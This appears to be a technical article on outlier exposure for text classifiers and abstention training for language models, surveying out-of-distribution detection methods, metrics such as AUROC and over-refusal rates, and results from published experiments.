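# Outlier exposure for text classifiers and teaching language models to say they do not know

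## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and the choice to abstain

Outlier exposure and refusal training are two methods for teaching a machine-learning model to hold back when it has no good answer. Outlier exposure is used with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Developers add examples from outside the classifier's task and train it to be unsure about them. Refusal training is used with language models, which write free text. Developers fine-tune the model, meaning they continue its training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. These include questions it cannot answer, with "I don't know" as the target. It is not clear whether either method teaches a model to recognize the limits of its competence in general, or only to hold back on inputs that look like the training examples.

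A classifier trained on film reviews to label text positive or negative will also give one of those labels to a page of a computer manual, because it has no third label to return. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the closed-set assumption behind this behaviour. Developers commonly build a model as though every later input will come from the same source as its training data. The manual page breaks that assumption because it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a different source than the data on which the model learned its task.

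Given an unfamiliar input, the classifier usually does not split its probability evenly between the two labels. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential function grows fast, so small differences between scores become large differences between probabilities. With two classes, a gap of one point gives the higher class 73%, and a gap of three points gives it 95%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

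Chatbots show much the same fault, although they don't choose from a list of labels. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked about his dissertation each gave a different wrong title.

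Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and his co-authors expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The other part concerns grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

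Abstention therefore needs an extra mechanism, such as a confidence threshold. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), a model outputs an answer with a confidence c, and the system shows the answer only if c reaches a chosen value γ. A model can instead abstain in words, though it may do so only partially. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, includes partial abstention, where a model disclaims knowledge and then guesses anyway.

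### Four reasons to abstain

One reason to abstain is that the input is OOD, as with the computer manual. The classifier has learned nothing relevant to the manual, even though the text itself is fine and a person could identify it at once.

A request can also be out of scope, meaning that the system was not built to handle it. Suppose a bank's assistant can only report a balance, block a card and transfer money, and a customer asks whether self-employed people can get a mortgage. The question uses the same vocabulary and tone as other customers' requests, but the assistant has no function for answering it.

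Some questions cannot be answered by anyone from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and distinguishes six situations that call for abstention. The question may have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal viewpoint, lack a detail in its context, leave the user's intention unclear, or concern events after the model's training. The last situation fits badly with the others, because people who follow the news may be able to answer a question about recent events even though the model cannot.

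Such a question is better described as unknown to this model. The same is true of Kalai's birthday, since he presumably knows it. What is unknown varies from model to model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can respond that it doesn't know, whereas a model that has learned some has to determine how confident it is.

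These reasons often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Kamath and colleagues note that question-answering models get a fair share of OOD questions right, so a system that refused every outlier would discard correct answers. Models also get familiar kinds of input wrong. The film-review classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained mislabelled 11.9% of ordinary test reviews, and it gave those wrong labels an average probability of 74%. Its average top probability was lower, at 62%, on reviews of consumer products, which were not in its training data. A threshold low enough to accept most film reviews would probably accept many of the mislabelled ones too.

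The dog owner's question looks like many ordinary medical questions, so a detector of strange inputs would not flag it. The language model underneath the bank's assistant may be perfectly able to explain mortgages, but the assistant has reason to decline because the bank built it to do something else.

The distinction between unanswerable and unknown is clear in principle but less clear in how models behave. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real names and discarding any result that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. A question about what such a term means is unanswerable because its premise is false, whereas a question about a rare real concept has a right answer that the model may not know. They compared how often models abstained on invented,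 rare and common concepts across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real ones, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. So these models treat concepts that do not exist rather like real ones that seldom appeared in their training data.

### Measuring confidence and refusal

The simplest confidence score for a classifier is the probability of its top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or, by Kamath and colleagues, MaxProb. It has served as a baseline for film reviews, images and task-oriented dialogue. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) includes one minus the MSP among its scores for detecting inputs outside a dialogue system's domain.

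A score can be misleading as a percentage and still useful for ranking. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen outlier a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. On the film-review classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% at telling product reviews from film reviews, and 82% at telling the classifier's errors from its successes. Outliers are much harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was only 61% when the outliers were words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire than tweets are.

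The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector must pick one. The false alarm rate at a fixed recall of outliers therefore serves as a second measure. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the probability that an ordinary input raises an alarm when the threshold catches N% of the outliers. If the rate at 95% recall is 30%, a user who wants to catch 95% of outliers must accept 300 false alarms per thousand ordinary inputs.

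For systems that answer questions, three other quantities matter more. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Kamath and colleagues plot its complement, which they call risk, against coverage. Over-refusal is abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly, and its rate is the share of such questions that the system refuses. Published over-refusal figures need some care because Wen and colleagues' formula counts every abstention on a question that human annotators marked as one to answer. A refusal that spared the user a wrong answer therefore counts against the model if the question was answerable in principle.

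The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a system refuses the right questions. Suppose that a model, forced to answer 100 questions, would get 60 right and 40 wrong. System A refuses 40 questions, of which the model would have got 36 wrong and 4 right. System B refuses 40 at random, of which the model would, on average, have got 16 wrong and 24 right.

| | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy on answered questions | Over-refusal |
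|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 of 60 |
| System A | 60 | 56 | 93% | 4 of 60 |
| System B | 60 | 36 | 60% | 24 of 60 |

Both systems refuse 40% of the time, so their coverage is 60%. Only A tends to refuse the questions that the model would get wrong if it had to answer. B's answers are exactly as reliable as those of the model that never refuses. On a leaderboard that counts right answers out of 100, however, A would score 56 and the model that never refuses would score 60.

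On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model answered slightly more of all the questions correctly, but the newer one was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for the older one. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had known only as much as o4-mini and abstained at random, it would have got about 12% of all questions right instead of 22%. This suggests that it abstained selectively, but does not prove it, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain and the figures do not include what the newer one would have answered on the questions it declined.

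### Four tests of a knowledge boundary

System A's score does not show how the system chooses which questions to refuse. Its refusals may depend on some internal trace of whether the model has the answer, or it may have learned that questions about minor eighteenth-century painters went with "I don't know" in training. Either could produce 93% on test questions that resemble the training questions.

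Outlier exposure and refusal training both train a model on a small sample of the inputs on which it should abstain. The training is useful only if the model also learns to abstain on such inputs outside the sample.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw a clear failure of this kind when they used ordinary images with added noise as their auxiliary outliers, the out-of-task examples used in training. The classifier "quickly memorized" the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. This is one reason the test outliers in such an experiment must not overlap with the training outliers. But separate datasets can still have a lot in common, and testing four kinds of transfer is more thorough.

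The most obvious test is whether abstention transfers to new topics. A model that has learned to refuse history questions it can't answer should also recognise which medical questions to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Wen and colleagues cite one group that argues this kind of refusal is independent of the task, and they also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that abstention training generalised poorly across domains and language models.

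A model may also face kinds of unanswerable question that it was not trained on. If a model trained to reject false premises has learned something general, it should also detect a missing detail, such as a weight, or an ambiguous request. Two results from Kirichenko and colleagues give reason to doubt that models generalize this way. In their tests, abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of questions without known answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. They also tested checkpoints from successive stages of Tülu 3's later training, which improved abstention overall but did little for questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. Neither result comes from training on one kind of unanswerable question and testing on another, so they show that models abstain more reliably on some kinds than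 others, but not how far training on one kind would improve abstention on the rest.

The way a question is worded can affect whether a model accepts an invented concept. When Jung and Gonen asked six small open models whether such a concept existed, the models treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When asked what the concept meant, they did so 33.4% of the time. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a subset of invented terms, the rates were 3% and 35%. The two questions are not strict paraphrases, since the second assumes that the concept exists. Still, new wordings should matter less than other unfamiliar inputs, because rephrasing a question does not change what a model knows. A model that can report that a term does not exist ought to be able to use that fact when asked to define it.

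The most demanding test puts the same question to models with different knowledge. Suppose one model can answer a question about an obscure chemist and another cannot. If refusals depend on knowledge, only the second model will refuse. A model that has merely learned to refuse whenever a name looks rare could pass tests on new topics and new wordings, because every field has rare names. It would fail this test by refusing a question about the chemist that it could have answered. To run the test, an experimenter can sort one set of questions separately for each model, according to what that model gets right, and compare refusals on the questions where the models differ.

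All four tests need to include questions the model can answer as well as ones it cannot, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass them all. In practice, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models abstained most reliably on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more than the other models on common concepts that do exist.

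## Outlier exposure for text classifiers

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018. They took classifiers that had already learned a task and trained them a little longer on a mixture of task examples and auxiliary outliers. In their version, the classifier keeps its existing classes, and training changes only the probabilities it gives them on unfamiliar text. The outliers need no individual labels because the target for each one is equal probability for every class.

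### The training objective

Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives its k classes for an input x, and let f_y(x) be the probability of the correct class y. Fine-tuning minimizes

average of [−ln f_y(x)] + λ × average of [H(U; f(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over task examples x, and it falls as the correct class gets more probability. The second term averages H(U; f(x′)) over auxiliary outliers x′. This is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k classes probability 1/k, to the classifier's output. It equals the negative of the average log probability across the k classes. The constant λ sets the weight of the outlier term.

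Suppose a film-review classifier gives a page of a computer manual a 95% probability of being positive and a 5% probability of being negative. The outlier term is then −½(ln 0.95 + ln 0.05), or about 1.52. At 99% and 1%, it rises to about 2.31. At 50% each, it falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, its minimum for two classes.

The slope of this term with respect to a class's raw score is that class's probability minus 1/k. For the 95–5 output, the slopes are +0.45 and −0.45, so a training step lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. The gap between the scores starts at nearly three points and shrinks until the output reaches 50–50, where both slopes are zero.

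A classifier could minimize the outlier term by assigning equal probability to every class on every input, but the classification term penalizes that. On a positive film review, lowering the probability of the correct label from 95% to 50% raises the classification loss from 0.05 to 0.69. To keep both terms low, the network has to use some feature that differs between the reviews and the outliers. The objective doesn't specify which feature, so it could be the presence of an opinion, the vocabulary of film, or just how one dataset's publisher spaced the punctuation.

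### Ten unseen sources of text

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three text classifiers. The first sorted online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into 20 topics, the second sorted questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types, and the third labelled film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Each was a two-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal summary after each word. The researchers trained each network for five epochs, or passes through the data, and then fine-tuned a copy with outlier exposure for two more, with λ set to 1.0.

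The researchers used individual sentences from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as the auxiliary outliers, after filtering out low-quality sentences. The test outliers came from ten other sources, including image captions, news text from a translation contest, restaurant reviews, emails, weblogs and IMDB film reviews. The researchers did not adjust the method for any of these sources, and they chose λ so that accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

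The main results table gives these averages over the ten sources, in percent:

| Classifier | False alarms at 90% recall, without outlier exposure | With it | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4 | 4.9 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| TREC | 43.5 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST | 74.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

For SST, the appendix lists slightly better means than the main table, with 25.3% false alarms and an AUROC of 90.1%. But the ten individual results above those means average 27.3% and 89.3%, which matches the main table. The paper also reports an AUROC of 90.1% for a variant that used Project Gutenberg books instead of Wikipedia as outliers, so the appendix means may be left over from that variant.

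The tests used one outlier for every five ordinary inputs. With 1,000 ordinary film reviews and 200 outliers, a threshold that catches 180 of the outliers would raise 749 false alarms before fine-tuning and 273 after, so the share of alarms that are genuine would rise from 19% to 40%. On TREC, the same calculation gives 8 false alarms after fine-tuning, with 96% of alarms genuine.

These large gains transferred from Wikipedia to text unlike an encyclopedia. It is less clear that the classifiers learned which texts they can't label correctly. Three of the ten sources in the SST test were collections of film reviews from IMDB, restaurant reviews from Yelp and product reviews from the web. A classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative could presumably label many of the IMDB reviews correctly. But every IMDB review counts as an outlier in the benchmark, and outlier exposure cut the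 false alarm rate on that source from 83.1% to 32.6%. In a deployed system, some of this improvement would show up as over-refusal.

The text results also don't cover the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary inputs. The closest experiment measured the calibration of image classifiers, or how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced the calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3%. But half of the test images were outliers, and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong, so lower confidence on outliers alone could account for the improvement.

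### Language models as detectors

The same researchers applied outlier exposure to small language models trained to predict the next word or character in the Penn Treebank, a corpus of mostly newspaper text. A model's anomaly score for a passage is the average negative log-probability it assigns to each word or character, so text that it predicts poorly counts as unfamiliar. The researchers fine-tuned the models with an added loss that pushed their predictions on WikiText-2 towards equal probability for every possible next word or character, then tested them on web answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and weblogs.

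The word-level model's false alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 48.5% to 0.98%. The character-level model's rate fell from 99.0% to 89.4%, and on weblogs it stayed at 100%. The character-level model's AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, so it ranked outliers better on average. But it still gave some outliers such low outlier scores that a threshold low enough to catch 90% of outliers also flagged most newspaper text.

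To prepare WikiText-2 for the character model, the researchers converted it to lower case and dropped every character that does not occur in the Penn Treebank. This removed some features a network could use to tell the two corpora apart, which may partly explain the smaller gain, although the two models also differ in other ways.

This kind of training deliberately makes a model bad at predicting Wikipedia text. That is harmless in a detector, but it would be a poor way to teach caution to a model that people want to ask about topics Wikipedia covers.

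### Cues that give the outliers away

Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the task data more closely. Without this step, they warn, the network may learn easy cues that reveal whether an input belongs to the task, which makes the detector weaker. For example, if all the film reviews were in lower case and all the Wikipedia sentences had capitals, a network could learn to assign low confidence to any text with a capital letter. It would do very well in training, but would later assign high confidence to a lower-case computer manual and low confidence to a review with capitals in a director's name. The paper gives no figures for text with and without preprocessing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

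Text classifiers are prone to shortcuts even without outlier training. *MASKER* (2020) reports that they rely too heavily on certain keywords, which makes them worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The image classifier that memorized a noise pattern, described in the previous section, shows that a model can rely entirely on a shortcut. Training with more elaborate artificial images worked little better than training with noise. When a second network generated outliers close to the boundary between classes, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate at 95% recall was 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% without outlier training. Fine-tuning with real, varied photographs lowered the rate to 11.8%.

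Varied outliers make any one shortcut less useful, because a cue that identifies one kind is missing from others. Salehi and colleagues also credit the method's success to the many variations in its auxiliary data. In the image experiments, the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection, rose from 78.5% with ten classes of outlier to 85.1% with 30, then levelled off, reaching 85.3% with 50. On SST, switching from Wikipedia to Project Gutenberg changed the AUROC by less than a point, which suggests that a network can learn much the same thing from quite different prose.

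A more obvious design would add a reject class for "none of the above" and train the classifier to put outliers there. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tried this and found that, even with outlier exposure, it detected outliers less well than uniform probabilities did. They report no numbers for this comparison and don't explain the result. The classifier may mostly learn what the training outliers look like. It would then give the reject class little probability when it sees an outlier unlike those, leaving the rest to the ordinary labels.

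### New classes in familiar text

All ten test sources in the 2018 experiments were separate datasets, with their own styles and subjects. A deployed classifier will also receive text that matches its training data in everything except its class, such as a news story on a topic missing from that data. To simulate this, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, removed one or more classes from four datasets and trained classifiers on the rest. The datasets covered types of question, news topics, emotions in tweets, and relations between people or things named in a sentence. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They then measured whether confidence was lower on the removed classes.

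Average AUROC with outlier exposure depended heavily on which outliers they used:

| Auxiliary outliers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 74.6% |
| Examples of new classes written by a language model | 76.0% |
| Real examples of the missing classes | 96.7% |

Training on Wikipedia added only 3.5 points. On the question dataset, it raised the AUROC from 76.6% to 85.0%, a useful gain but well short of the 99.3% in the 2018 experiment, which used a different network and a finer set of question types. On the relation dataset, the AUROC stayed at about 46%, worse than chance. Training on real examples of the missing classes raised it to 89.0%, so the networks could evidently learn to separate the new classes from the old ones, but they did not learn this from Wikipedia.

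Real examples of future classes are not available in practice, so Xu and colleagues used language models to generate some. They prompted GPT-3 with the names of the existing classes to continue the list, then removed synonyms of existing classes and the names of withheld classes. They then used a smaller model, GPT-J, to generate 100,000 examples of the new classes in the style of the dataset.

Outlier exposure on these examples lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from TREC from 96.6% to 71.3%, and on the other three datasets by an average of 0.6 points. Xu and his co-authors attribute the loss to generated examples that belonged to classes the classifier already knew. They checked a sample of the generated news stories by hand and found that 41% belonged to a new class and about half to a known one. Uniform targets train the classifier to stop distinguishing its own classes on such examples.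 Accuracy fell most on TREC because it had only 2,800 training questions, compared with 100,000 generated ones. When the researchers shrank the training set for news topics, outlier exposure lowered accuracy there by more than 35 points.

They replaced the uniform target with a penalty that applies only when an outlier gets more confidence than a task example. If a generated story gets 70% and a real one 90%, the penalty is zero. If the figures are reversed, it is 0.20. The classifier can therefore stay fairly confident on outliers, provided it is more confident on real examples. With the generated examples, this loss reached an average AUROC of 79.4% and kept any drop in accuracy below 0.2 points on every dataset. With real examples of the missing classes, it reached only 88.0%, against 96.7% for uniform targets. The uniform target, which is stricter, thus works better when the outliers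 are clean but worse when many of them are mislabelled.

### Outliers made from the training text

Other researchers have made outliers by damaging the task's own examples. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) groups these methods with three others: taking sentences from other corpora, mixing the internal representations of examples from different classes, and training a separate network to generate outliers.

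In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) masked words in a text one at a time, starting with those the classifier's attention weighted most heavily. They stopped when the classifier's internal representation of the text was further from the known classes than that of any training example. A film review masked this way keeps its general style but loses the words that made it positive or negative. The researchers then trained the classifier to distinguish the masked texts from the originals.

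They reverse the false alarm rate above by setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass and reporting the percentage of outliers that also pass. For a classifier trained on SST and tested with Yelp reviews as outliers, 92.8% of the outliers passed under MSP, compared with 36.8% under the new method. The new method also used a different score, based on distances between internal representations, and a loss that groups examples by class. With that score and a similar loss but no outliers in training, 60.2% passed. The damaged reviews therefore account for less than half of the improvement.

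On another test, the method brought almost no benefit. The outliers were IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, and 93.8% of them passed, compared with 93.0% under MSP. But an edited review is still a film review with a definite sentiment, so it is reasonable for a sentiment classifier to label it. A poor detection score on this test therefore doesn't show that the classifier answers when it shouldn't.

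Damaged text is easy to recognize because the symbol that replaces a masked word never appears in a real review. Kim and colleagues replaced the symbol with random words during training, and the AUROC on the Yelp test rose from 91.7% to 92.8%. They credit the greater variety of outliers, but removing the symbol may also have helped. They also found that detection got worse when they masked so much that the outliers were far from the task data. This agrees with the earlier finding that outliers should superficially resemble the task data.

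*Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models* (2022) describes almost the reverse of Kim's procedure, keeping the keywords and removing random words around them. A classifier that has learned to be unsure about these texts cannot rely on keywords alone, whereas Kim's procedure teaches it to be unsure when the keywords are missing. Real outliers can contain the keywords or lack them. An article on the economics of film distribution uses the vocabulary of film without being a review, while a computer manual doesn't use that vocabulary at all.

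Kim and colleagues also compared uniform targets with a loss that treats outliers as their own class and pushes the classes apart internally. On the Yelp test, uniform targets reached an AUROC of 85.7% and the other loss reached 92.8%. The comparison used the distance-based score, which depends on the internal separation that the second loss trains. It doesn't show which loss would do better if the detector used the output probabilities, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 result on reject classes, although it seems to.

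### Outliers written by larger models

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, returned to generated outliers with much stronger models. Llama 3 70B wrote the outliers, and the classifier was a fine-tuned Llama-2 13B with two task labels and a third label for outliers, in effect a reject class. In one task, it judged whether comments from news sites were toxic. They used the same reversed measure as Kim and colleagues, the share of outliers that pass when 95% of ordinary inputs do:

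| Outliers in the toxicity test | MSP, no outlier training | Trained on generated outliers | Trained on real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Python problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.06% |
| ToxiGen statements | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

The generated outliers did nearly as well as real ones. But Abbas and colleagues generated outliers to match each test dataset, so most of these results show that imitations can replace real examples of a known kind of outlier, not that the classifier can handle a kind nobody anticipated. A smaller experiment came closer to testing that. The classifier trained on generated counterparts of ToxiGen and the maths problems let no Python problems pass, although its training had included none. This is a fairly easy case of transfer, because maths and code both look very unlike comments on a news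 site.

The ToxiGen row has the same problem as the IMDB reviews. ToxiGen consists of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, which a toxicity classifier is meant to tell apart. A classifier that puts a subtly hateful statement in the outlier class has detected a change of dataset, but it has not identified the statement as toxic, which is what a moderator would want it to do.

Results were much weaker when the ordinary inputs and the outliers both concerned harmful requests and differed only in the type of harm. The classifier had learned to judge responses about non-violent unethical behaviour. After training with generated outliers, 55.8% of examples about sexual content, drugs and weapons still passed as ordinary inputs, as did 66.4% of those about discrimination and hate speech. Training on real outliers reduced these rates to 22.0% and 50.6%, but with the real outliers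 about sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the original task fell from 83.5% to 68.9%.

The reject class itself seems to have contributed little. When Abbas and his co-authors trained a separate detector and left the original toxicity classifier unchanged, 8.1% of the film reviews passed, compared with 10.2% for the three-label version. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, whereas the three-label version had reduced it to 90.0%. They did not test uniform targets.

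One experiment defined outliers as the category of text that a reward model judges poorly. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses so that developers can use the scores in training. This one picked the better response in 98% of comparisons about chat but only 58% of those about reasoning, where guessing would get 50%. A detector trained on generated examples separated the two categories with 94.8% accuracy. A developer could use it to ignore scores that are barely better than chance. But because the detector sorts text by category, the developer would also discard correct judgements about reasoning and keep errors about chat.

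*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that can learn from a few auxiliary outliers or none. It uses a language model's internal representation of each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas simpler detectors average over the whole text. Without any outliers, it reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positives from 27.8% to 4.7% on a summarization dataset. On English–French translation, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

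## What pretrained transformers detect without outlier training

The networks in the 2018 outlier exposure experiments were small and learned their tasks from a few thousand labelled examples. By 2020, developers more often built a text classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained transformer such as BERT. A transformer represents each word in a passage using the words around it, and in pretraining it learns to predict missing words across billions of words of text. This pretraining might already prepare a classifier to be unsure about text outside its task. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that had seen no outliers during fine-tuning in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*.

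### Generalizing and detecting

The researchers divide robustness into two abilities. A model generalizes if it still does its task on text from a new source, and it detects OOD text if it gives lower confidence to inputs that belong to none of its classes. A film-review classifier should generalize to reviews from another website and detect that a computer manual is OOD.

To measure generalization, they trained models on one source and tested them on another. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. After training on image captions, an LSTM, a recurrent network much like the GRUs of 2018, gave ratings that correlated at 0.76 with the correct ones on new image captions but only 0.38 on video captions. RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, reached 0.94 on both. It was less robust when trained on headlines and tested on other news text, where the correlation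 fell from 0.913 to 0.755.

For the detection test, they trained classifiers on SST-2, the two-label version of the film-review dataset, and used MSP as the confidence score. The outliers came from five sources: newsgroup posts, image captions, news text from a translation contest, and two collections of sentence pairs built to test logical inference. These are the averages over the five sources, in percent:

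| Classifier | False alarms at 95% recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in a text and ignores their order. Word2vec and GloVe each learn a fixed vector for every word from a large text collection, and an LSTM or convolutional network (ConvNet) learns to combine these vectors.

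Random scores would give a false alarm rate of 95% and an AUROC of 50%, so the bag-of-words model and the LSTM detected almost nothing on average. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model's AUROC was 17%, so it was usually more confident about a post than about a film review.

RoBERTa had the highest AUROC of the six but a higher false alarm rate than either version of BERT. The difference comes mainly from image captions and news text. On captions, RoBERTa's AUROC was close to BERT Base's (89% versus 93%), but its false alarm rate was much higher (61% versus 22%). RoBERTa evidently gave most captions low confidence and a minority very high confidence. To catch 95% of the captions, a developer would have to set the threshold so high that it also rejected most film reviews.

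Three of the five sources also appeared in the 2018 tests, so the results can be roughly compared with those from outlier exposure. On image captions, the 2018 network reached an AUROC of 88.3% after outlier exposure, and BERT Base reached 93% without it. BERT also did better on one of the collections of inference sentences, with 92% against 86.8%, but did worse on news text, with 85% against 92.9%. The two studies prepared some of the data differently, so small gaps mean little. Still, a film-review classifier with pretraining alone seems to detect outliers about as well as a smaller network with outlier exposure.

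### Explaining the gain

One explanation is that pretraining exposes a network to many kinds of text, so it may represent a news sentence differently from a film review even before fine-tuning. A network trained only on film reviews does not need to develop features that distinguish news from image captions. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, the same kinds of text used as auxiliary outliers in 2018.

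But pretraining, unlike outlier exposure, happens before the classifier has any classes, so it cannot train the classifier to assign low confidence to Wikipedia text. It can only make the difference between Wikipedia and film reviews easier to represent. Whether the classifier's confidence reflects that difference depends on the fine-tuning.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept diverse pretraining data as a partial explanation and suggest that the amount of data may help too. But they point out that GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion. If the amount of text were enough, classifiers built on GloVe should have been the better detectors.

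That is a good argument against the amount of training text being the whole explanation, but a weaker one against prior exposure. GloVe may have been trained on more text, but it provides only a vector for each word. An LSTM that uses those vectors must still learn from film reviews how words combine into sentences, whereas a BERT classifier starts with a whole network already trained on varied text.

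Comparing RoBERTa with BERT Large is a cleaner test of the effect of pretraining data quantity, because the two networks have similar designs and RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. RoBERTa generalized better from SST-2 to the longer film reviews in the IMDb dataset, with 92.8% accuracy against 88.3%. At a strict detection threshold, however, its false alarm rate on outliers was 12.5 points higher.

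The researchers argue that higher accuracy on the original task is not a sufficient explanation either, since earlier work had found that accuracy gains did not reliably carry over to new data. Finally, they suggest that the pretraining task itself helps. In earlier experiments with images, training a network on targets derived from the input, without human labels, had improved both generalization and detection. The 2020 study compares existing models that differ in several respects, so it cannot separate the effect of the pretraining task from the effects of the data and the network's design.

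Pretraining may not protect a model against mistakes in its training labels. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) randomly swapped positive and negative labels in two film-review datasets and left the test reviews unchanged. According to their summary, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 80.4% for transformers and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs. But in the appendix, 80.4% is the figure for BERT Base alone. BERT Large and RoBERTa reached 88.0% and 88.7%, higher than both LSTMs, though they also lost more accuracy than the LSTMs did.

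The experiment therefore only modestly supports the claim in the paper's title, and it concerns bad labels rather than unfamiliar inputs. It is still relevant to outlier training, where bad labels can be common, as they were among the news stories that Xu and colleagues generated.

### Reviews from another website

The IMDb result also changes how to interpret the 2018 benchmark, which counted every IMDb review as an outlier for the SST classifier. SST contains short reviews by professional critics and IMDb contains full-length reviews by the public, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves described the two datasets in 2018 as having similar statistics.

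In 2020, a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 labelled 92.8% of IMDb reviews correctly, only 2.8 points below its accuracy on SST-2. A detector that rejected 1,000 of these reviews would prevent about 72 wrong labels and discard about 928 right ones. The LSTMs in the study labelled 78% and 82% of IMDb reviews correctly, so the recurrent network of 2018 could probably have labelled most of them correctly too. A model may be able to label reviews from another dataset, so a benchmark that treats all of them as beyond its ability rewards over-refusal.

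*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) helps explain why this happens by dividing the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which do not. In a review, words of praise are semantic features, and the words "film" and "restaurant" are background. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is mostly a background shift, while a news story on a topic that is not among the classifier's labels is a semantic shift.

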